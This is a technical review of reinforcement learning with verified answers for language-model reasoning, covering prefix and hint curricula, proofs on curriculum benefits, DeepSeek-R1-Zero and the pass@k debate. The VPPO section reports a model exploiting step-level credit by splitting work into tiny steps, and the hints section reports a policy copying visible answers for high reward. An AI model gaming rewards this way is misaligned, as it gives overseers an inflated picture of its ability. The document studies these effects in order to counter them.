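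Amani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 worked examples of this length. The model learned the output format but not the parity rule, and its reward then stayed at 0.1 under ordinary GRPO, the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer. AdaBack solved the task in under 700 iterations. The mixture method of Xi and colleagues reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

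Revealing a prefix helps in two ways here. First, the model only has to get the last pair right, which it does half the time by chance. Second, the same prefix has two correct endings, which differ in both Y and Z, so the model learns from its successes that flipping Y requires flipping Z. It then has to learn a parity of two unknown bits instead of three, which takes fewer examples.

The results on mathematics problems are more modest. The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. DeepScaleR is the hardest of the problem sets, and the paired version of GSM8K joins two problems into one to make the solutions longer.

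| Method | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Paired GSM8K, 3B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the pretrained model | 7.9 | 63.7 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, then GRPO | 36.7 | 72.7 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| Mixture of fixed prefixes | 41.5 | 74.2 | – | 9.6 |
| AdaBack on the pretrained model | 39.2 | 73.3 | 49.2 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 42.2 | 12.5 |

On the paired problems, GRPO alone never began to learn. Fine-tuning on the same worked solutions removed most of that difficulty, so the fairest comparison for AdaBack is with this second row, where its advantage is between 0.6 and 6.5 points. AdaBack did not help when the model could already solve nearly all of the training problems, as with an instruction-tuned Llama on the MATH benchmark. An earlier study by Havrilla and colleagues, which Amani and colleagues cite, also found negligible gains from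 starting partway through solutions.

Whether to train in order or on a mixture seems to depend on how common easy examples are. Amani and colleagues cite theoretical work on parity in which ordering helps if easy examples are rare, while a mixture can be more efficient if they are common. In the parity task, most random cuts leave many pairs to guess, so easy examples are rare. GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so cutting them at line breaks gives many easy examples, which fits the mixture's slightly better result there. AdaBack has a different weakness on very large datasets. If the trainer seldom returns to the same problem, it has no history for that problem and has to use the average prefix length across all problems.

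### What the proof requires

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training in stages can remove the exponential growth in the work needed to learn a task. Its general theorem considers K targets between the starting model and the full task. Each target's outputs are about C times as likely under that target as under the one before it. Learning the full task directly then takes work on the order of C^K, while learning it in stages takes work on the order of K × C. With C = 2 and K = 20, these are about a million and 40, the same figures as for token reversal.

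They then work out the case of a reasoning tree. At each step the model picks one of about d inputs and combines it with its running result, as when it computes the parity of k hidden bits one bit at a time. The starting model picks at random, so it follows the right path and stops in the right place with probability of about 1/d^(k+1). The number of samples needed for high accuracy, ignoring logarithms, is

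- at least on the order of d^(2k+2) when training on the full task
- at most on the order of (k + 1) × d² when training in stages

With d = 10 inputs and k = 4 hidden bits, training directly on full outputs takes about ten billion samples, while starting from part of a correct solution takes about 500. If the correct path turns up once in N samples, direct training needs about N² samples. This is because a wrong set of bits still earns the reward half the time, so picking the right first bit raises the success rate only slightly. Detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² samples, and for the first pick g is about 1/d^(k+1). If the output ends right after the pick, g is about 1/d.

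A trainer can create stages by revealing a correct prefix and gradually shortening it, as in the experiments above, or by cutting off the model's output after one step, then after two, and so on, and checking each partial result. The second method needs no written solution, but the checker has to know the correct result for every stage, not just the final answer. For some tasks, shorter problems provide these results without extra work. Ran-Milo and colleagues did something similar when they trained on graph problems that start near the end of the chain.

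The theorem also depends on conditions that ordinary reasoning only partly meets. The starting model must give the correct path some probability. The jumps in difficulty must be of similar size, so one stage that is much harder than the rest would make the search long again. In the tree, every problem requires the same sequence of picks, and the model can already carry out each step once it has picked the right input. Training adjusts only one matrix of attention weights.

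The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Bu and colleagues allow the direct learner one gradient step and the staged learner k + 1. The lower bound therefore does not cover a direct learner that improves over many updates. They acknowledge that the bound is also not tight. For parity, they give a best possible rate of about d^k, which is far below d^(2k+2) but still exponential in the number of steps.

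### Prefixes from the model's own attempts

When no worked solution is available, a trainer can look for a useful starting point in the model's own failed attempts. If every answer in a group is wrong, *ExTra* picks a promising partial solution from those answers and puts it in the prompt of a later batch. The model trains only on the text it writes after the partial solution.

Let p₀ be the chance of success from the beginning and q the chance of success from a given prefix. Starting from the prefix changes the expected number of attempts per success from 1/p₀ to 1/q, so it helps if q is greater than p₀ and hurts if q is less. Because p₀ is the average of q over all the prefixes the model might write, at least one prefix is as good as starting over.

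In token reversal, starting from randomly chosen prefixes doesn't help on average. With 20 tokens, an untrained model gets the first ten all right once in 1,024 attempts. Its chance of finishing correctly from there is also 1 in 1,024, about a thousand times higher than from scratch, but from an incorrect prefix it is zero. So a trainer that picks prefixes at random usually makes the correct answer impossible to reach.

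The method therefore depends on recognising a good prefix. *ExTra* measures the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities and prefers prefixes where it is low. In a test on 600 prefixes from 22 hard mathematics problems, with 16 continuations each, this measure predicted success better than 20 others, including several that used the correct answer. But its rank correlation with success was only −0.23. The test also included only problems that the model sometimes solved, so it provides little evidence about problems that the model never solves.

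Restarting raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks only slightly, from 47.1% with GRPO to 48.0%, and it lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 65.2%. Repeatedly continuing from similar prefixes narrows the range of solutions that the model tries. The full method, which also rewards correct answers that differ from earlier correct ones, reached 52.0% and 73.2% on these measures. Most of the improvement came from the extra reward, which gave 51.1% and 70.6% without any restarts.

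A failed attempt can also be useful without a restart, if the trainer knows where it went wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. For 8 of these problems, all 32 answers were wrong, but at least one continuation of a correct opening succeeded. This is limited evidence that correct openings help, because 32 continuations of each opening add as many as 1,024 attempts per problem, and they report no equal number of fresh attempts for comparison.

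The training method VPPO has a second model judge each step and find the first wrong one. Every token of a correct answer gets a score of 1, as usual. In a wrong answer, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean score from each token's score to get its advantage. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and the correct openings cover 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their tokens. The answers' average scores are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the mean is 0.15. Tokens in the correct openings get an advantage of +0.35 and all the others get −0.15, whereas GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing from this group.

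This is close to sequential credit in token reversal, and in both cases the reward comes from a judge that can tell where a solution goes wrong. For a tree of H reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare, Liu and colleagues prove that learning from the final answer takes at least on the order of 2^H/H samples, while learning with the extra credit takes at most on the order of H. For 20 steps, that is about 52,000 samples against 20, leaving out constants and logarithms.

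Real judges are less reliable, so Liu and colleagues use theirs only to locate the first error. When they averaged the judge's step scores into the reward, accuracy fell below GRPO's on all three models they trained. With VPPO, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 1.9 points, for example from 33.7% to 35.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge increased the running time by about a tenth.

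The model also learned to exploit the credit. It had to number its steps, and it began to split its work into many tiny ones. An error then fell into a smaller step, so more of the text before it counted as correct. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding credit from the end of each correct opening, over a length equal to the question's. They say this length worked best in their tests but is probably not best everywhere.

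### Hints and the risk of depending on them

A model that always sees part of the solution may learn to use it instead of learning to reason. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation. Each hard problem requires four decisions, drawn from eight types that recur across problems, and the starting policy does not favor the right choice on any of them. Each problem comes with a reference solution that is wrong for three of the eight types.

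| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems, without hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| Imitating the reference, together with reinforcement learning | 12.8% |
| Full reference always visible | about 1%, the level of chance |
| Hints that fade, learning only from verified successes | 99.5% |

With the full reference always visible, the policy could copy the final answer without learning to make the decisions. Imitation trained it to repeat the reference's mistakes. If the four decisions were independent draws from the eight types, the reference would get all four right about 15% of the time, close to where imitation levelled off.

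The successful method, RGPO, first lets the model try each problem without help. If every attempt fails, RGPO reveals one more segment of the solution on the next pass over the data, and if any attempt succeeds, it reveals one fewer. With four unaided attempts per problem, the hints shrink on average once each attempt has more than a 16% chance of success. When a hint is due, the model also writes new answers using the hint, and RGPO keeps one only if it scores higher than all the unaided answers. It then trains the model to produce that answer from the original question alone, which guards against dependence on hints.

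In the simulation, RGPO kept an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run, but these were enough for the policy to learn decisions that recur in many other problems. When Phan and colleagues removed the requirement that a hinted answer beat the unaided ones, the policy did about as poorly as one trained to imitate the faulty reference.

They also prove, for a simplified model with two possible responses, that the time to reach a given success rate grows like log(1/p₀) with hints and at least like 1/p₀ without them, where p₀ is the starting chance of success. If p₀ is one in a million, log(1/p₀) is about 14. The theorem assumes that a strong enough hint gives the model at least some fixed probability of success, however small p₀ is, which would not hold if the model could not follow the hint.

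GRPO raised the language model Qwen2.5-3B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 16.1% to 19.7%, and RGPO raised it to 26.8%. The best of six other methods that use reference solutions reached 21.8%. None of the tests included hints. In a separate run with a vision-language model, always showing the full solution during training quickly produced high training rewards and very short answers, but the model did worse without the solution. Amani and colleagues had earlier seen a milder form of this problem. Training slowed when their model seldom practised without a prefix, so they now hide the whole solution in a random tenth of cases.

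Even when hints are necessary, a longer one is not always better. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, study what to put into a GRPO group in which every answer failed. The model continues from a prefix of t tokens of the reference solution, and if the result is wrong, the reference itself takes its place. Ideally the model would learn from its own correct answers, since text it would hardly ever write is hard to learn from. They calculate the distance (the KL divergence) between the answers this procedure yields and the model's own correct ones:

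distance = log(p / π(r)) − d × S + (1 − d) × log(1 − d)

Here p is the model's chance of success, π(r) is the probability it gives to the reference, d is the probability that the continuation is correct and different from the reference, and S is the surprisal of the rest of the reference after the prefix. The first term does not depend on the prefix and the last is at most about 0.37 in size, so a good prefix makes d × S large. A longer prefix tends to raise d but lowers S.

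Suppose the whole reference has a surprisal of 100. If a prefix leaves 25 of that and the model then succeeds 44% of the time, d × S is 11. If a shorter prefix leaves 50 and the model succeeds only 24% of the time, d × S is 12, so the shorter prefix is slightly better even though the model fails more often. These success rates are close to those Wang and colleagues measured late in training, when their method began to favour the shorter prefix. In token reversal, d is always zero because the only correct continuation is the reference, so no choice of prefix improves on plain imitation.

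Their method, ARG, learns from its own continuations how much to reveal. They compared it with simpler ways of repairing failed groups on five competition benchmarks with 30 problems each, counting the problems that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts. The figures are for Qwen3-4B:

| Treatment of all-fail groups | Problems solved, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 96 |
| Insert the reference solution | 85 |
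| Sample eight more answers without a prefix | 90 |
| Continue from prefixes (ARG) | 101 |

Inserting the reference did worse than leaving the failed groups alone, which fits the argument that models learn poorly from unfamiliar text. Extra sampling also did worse than GRPO, which the theory does not explain. ARG found a usable answer for 66% of the failed groups, compared with 32.5% for extra sampling. However, ARG's lead over the alternatives is not large. It solved 101 problems, while an older method that also continues from expert prefixes solved 100. On the larger Qwen3-8B, ARG solved 105, the older method 101, and GRPO 94.

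## Full-size language models trained on verified answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve competition problems without being shown solutions or given hints or rewards for intermediate steps. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned on example solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (or code that passed its tests) and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

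DeepSeek used GRPO with 32 questions per update and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million outputs over 10,400 updates. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the same figures in the *Nature* version. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Outputs grew steadily during training to thousands of tokens. At update 8,200, DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

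### Why the run had enough successes to learn from

If every question had a 15.6% chance of a correct answer, only 7% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct one. For an untrained transformer reversing ten binary tokens, the figure is 98%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so more than 7% of the groups for AIME-level questions would have contained no correct answer. But the model could learn from easier questions in the meantime, and early in training it reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH.

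DeepSeek-V3-Base got its head start from pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek found that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other models' reasoning. As a check, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning models appeared. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

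DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their outputs became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model requires a large model. The result for Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that heavy pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for small size, as fine-tuning did for the film line in the experiments by Clay and colleagues.

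### How an answer of 10,000 tokens can be right

Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. About one answer in 22,000 would then be correct (0.999^10,000). At that rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run would have produced one correct answer every 43 updates on average.

Real models do far better. DeepSeek-R1, the successor that DeepSeek built with additional fine-tuning, solved 61.8% of 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, and its reasoning averaged 8,793 tokens. If every token were decisive, the model could make only one mistake in about 18,000 tokens to achieve this. Full-size models now provide some evidence on each of the three reasons the first section gave for why the formula can fail.

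The idea that few tokens are decisive has the best evidence. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

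If each token in a 10,000-token answer were right 99.9% of the time and every token had to be right, one answer in 22,000 would be correct. If only 4% of the tokens had to be right, 67% of answers would be correct. This is only a rough illustration, because the 4% are the positions where training changed the model's preference. Some of those changes surely make no difference, and an error elsewhere could still ruin an answer. Each borrowed token also changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the base model's 3,248.

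The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Replacing later tokens with the trained model's choices added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions recovered little of this, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choices and not from less random sampling. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several model families. Training mainly changed the ranking of tokens that the base model already favoured, at the few points where it was uncertain.

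The evidence for recovery from mistakes is more indirect. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. But such words do not prove that a model corrects anything. When Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to insert words like "Wait" into the base model's answers, they did not get the benefit that the borrowed tokens had given. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its use of these words fell by half, while its accuracy did not change on the problems it finished both before and after training.

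A comparison with voting is more convincing. A model that can return to an earlier step should gain more from one long answer than from many short, independent ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8% with a single answer. DeepSeek attributes the difference to backtracking and self-correction, but the two models differ in many other ways, so those abilities are unlikely to explain all of it.

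Many correct routes must also exist, because models that sample their tokens at random rarely write the same text twice, yet they often answer correctly. Sixteen answers from Qwen3-4B-Base to the same AIME problem had 15.6 different openings on average, and the model solves 71% of the easier problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Nobody seems to have counted the routes, though, and answers with different wording may still contain the same few decisions.

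### Length is a poor measure of difficulty

In practice, models write longer answers to harder problems, and being allowed to write more helps, even though a longer answer is less likely to be right under the formula q^H. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for simple competition problems and over 18,000 for the hardest.

Yang measured the effect of the token limit by comparing 20 published models with the models they had started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before their answers. On physics problems with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their answers, and an unfinished answer scores zero. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, they finished 82% to 93%.

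In one test, Yang picked the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models under a 4,000-token limit. The starting models scored 0.44 on these problems and the trained models 0.68. With a 64,000-token limit, the starting models scored 0.80. Their weights were the same, so their chance of success rose only because their answers could be longer.

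This also changes what models learn from reinforcement learning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how many answers finished within the limit. When a group contains both finished and unfinished answers, the first difference the reward reflects is whether an answer finished. Models therefore learn to write less when trained with a short limit, and often learn to write more when trained with a long one.

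To predict whether reinforcement learning will work, a developer should therefore estimate the success probability p at the training limit rather than infer it from answer length. A few hundred sampled answers are enough unless p is very small.

### New abilities or better odds

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold, but this does not show whether it learned to solve problems that its base model could not. The base model might already have been able to solve most of the problems R1-Zero solved, but only occasionally, and training might only have made those successes more frequent.

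Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) of base models and their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

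Training can raise average accuracy and reduce pass@k at the same time. Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and that training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%:

| Attempts k | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 56% |

GRPO can easily produce this pattern. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so a hard problem often gives no signal while easier ones change the shared weights. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Increasing the group size from eight to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still had higher pass@k at large k. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

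With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On the 2024 AIME, 5 of 6 problems did, excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore explains few of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

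Later work mostly supports their finding. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so correct answers were not rare.

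Yang measured how much the 20 published models gained on problems that their starting models had finished eight times and got wrong every time. With so few attempts, a model misses some problems by chance, so Yang subtracted what the starting models scored on problems that the trained models had missed. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. About five of these apparent gains (3.5%) held up after further sampling or reading.

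### The case for new abilities

Training on another model's solutions extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. In DeepSeek's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, while one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached 72.6%. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can get such gains from its own outputs.

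Several groups argue that it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on final answers does encourage sound reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training that moves from easier to harder problems. A team led by Mingjie Liu reported in 2025 that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison includes ProRL v2, which came from that approach. On physics problems at its training limit, ProRL v2's whole gain came from finishing more answers.

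Studies of the models' internal workings disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that played no measurable role early in training but a significant one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model wrote but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. A new feature might only increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, so neither finding establishes what the models can solve.

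The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues show both effects in a setting with few enough possible moves to measure each one's probability. On easier puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move with a probability below 5%, and sometimes strengthened the wrong move that the model already favoured.

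*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains such mixed results by modelling an LLM as picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Training shifts probability between strategies. A problem becomes easier if the favoured strategy solves it and harder if it needs one that the LLM now rarely picks, so pass@k can rise or fall.

The strongest evidence that a model can learn a task after scoring zero on it comes from small tasks. But in Qu's string experiments, only Gemma-3-1B learned after scoring zero on the tests. It had already solved a few training prompts, so its true chance of success was not zero.

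*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this idea in 400 runs on a game in which a model can use different tools to get past obstacles. Before training, it uses the base model to calculate the expected number of groups, over the whole run, in which at least one attempt uses the new tool and wins. This number predicted whether the model learned the new action. Yang saw the same in a small training run on physics problems that the model almost never solved. The solve rate for a problem rose only after the model had sampled a success on it. Describing the problem's physical set-up to the model during training did not clearly improve its performance on new problems.

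The two sides may therefore disagree less than it seems. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving each problem of some type. It would almost always fail a test of 1,024 attempts at one problem, so the problem would count as unsolvable. But a training run of 5.3 million outputs on such problems would contain about 53 successes. If the problems share a skill, the model could learn it from those successes, and its pass@1,024 on new problems could rise from about 1% to nearly 100%.

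Whether this happens depends on how much the problems have in common. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went through its questions only 1.6 times, so the model made 16 or 32 attempts at each. With so few attempts, it could learn to solve a very hard problem only from successes on other problems. Competition problems have less in common with one another than token reversal prompts do, which may explain why Yang and Yue and colleagues found so few newly solved ones. Their evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from particular training recipes, so it does not rule out larger effects in bigger models or with other recipes.

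### Longer answers and more varied ones

If learning depends on how many successes a run contains, researchers can try to get more out of each attempt. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, reward models for writing more when they fail. Their argument begins with a lemma about the probability of sampling an answer of length L:

P(length L) < (1 − ε)^(L−1)

Here ε, a constant between 0 and 1, is the minimum chance of the answer ending at each step. If ε were 0.001, fewer than one answer in 22,000 would reach 10,000 tokens.

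That is the same figure as in the calculation about correct answers, but the lemma only concerns how often a model keeps writing, and an answer's length doesn't determine whether it is correct. The bound is also weak when ε is tiny, and a model that has learned to end its answer only after reaching a conclusion gives the end marker almost no probability in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's average of 8,793 tokens would be impossible if ε were anywhere near 0.001.

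The method does not depend on the lemma. It reduces the reward for a wrong answer that is shorter than a target, which is the length of the starting model's answer to the same question plus a fixed number of tokens. Correct answers earn the usual reward at any length. The method also penalizes answers that repeat the same short phrase too often, because a model could otherwise reach the target length through repetition. Compared with standard training, the method raised average accuracy by 4.4% on problems like those in training and by 2.7% on others.

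When every answer in a group is wrong, this gives the answers different rewards, so GRPO's advantages are no longer zero, but they only push the model towards longer wrong answers. That helps if the model was stopping too early, though it would not help in token reversal, where every answer has the same length. Yang's results also suggest caution, since longer answers can hit the length limit in training and earn nothing.

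Another approach is to make the model's attempts at a question differ from each other. In ordinary training, the model writes each answer without seeing the others, so it can repeat the same mistake in all of them. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Kang and Zhang (2025) have the model write a series of short plans, showing it the earlier plans each time and telling it to write a different one. The model then expands each plan separately into a full answer. The update treats each answer as a response to the original question alone, so the trained model does not need the earlier plans.

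Avoiding repeated plans can help a lot when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose it chooses between three plans with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and only the last one works. Independent attempts take 100 tries on average to find it, and 16 attempts all miss it 85% of the time. A model that never repeated a plan would find it in at most three tries. The advantage depends on there being few distinct plans, so ruling out one token sequence at a time would achieve almost nothing.

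Kang and Zhang tested the idea with a list of 20 hidden Chinese place names, where naming any of them earned a reward. With ordinary training, the model found one name and then repeated it, so it covered 5% of the list. With sequential sampling, it covered 77%. The method also worked on a model that had already settled on one name.

They also trained a small model on three puzzle environments in which it takes a series of actions. The table gives the success rates:

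| Environment | Before training | Standard method | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| Countdown (reaching a number with arithmetic) | 15% | 50% | 57% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling in) | 19% | 21% | 26% |

The model already solved at least 9% of the problems in each environment, so these results show faster learning from successes it could already produce. On the place-name task, the evaluation found no correct answers at the start, but the first success required only guessing a place name, which also happened with ordinary training.

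### Tasks that take hours

Mathematics answers are quick to check, but each attempt can take much longer when a model has to run programs, read the results and try again. DeepSeek reports that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because long evaluation times slowed training.

The scores are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9%, and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, scored 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 49.2%, but its training mixed several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to either one.

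The delay matters because training needs many updates in sequence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took about 198 hours on 512 processors, or roughly 69 seconds each. If every attempt took an hour and each update waited for all its attempts, the same number of updates would take more than 14 months, even if the attempts ran in parallel. DeepSeek proposed evaluating attempts asynchronously, so that training can continue while slow evaluations finish. The model would then learn partly from outputs sampled by older versions of itself.

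Long tasks also make it harder to work out which actions mattered. The survey by Yang and colleagues finds that nearly all current methods judge each action by the result of the whole attempt. Some researchers argue that training a second network to predict the final reward from a partial attempt would help with long tasks. DeepSeek considers such predictions inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end, which is one reason it chose GRPO.

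How rare success is depends on more than the number of hours or tokens. An agent that can run its tests and fix what fails has more chances to recover than one that must get everything right the first time.
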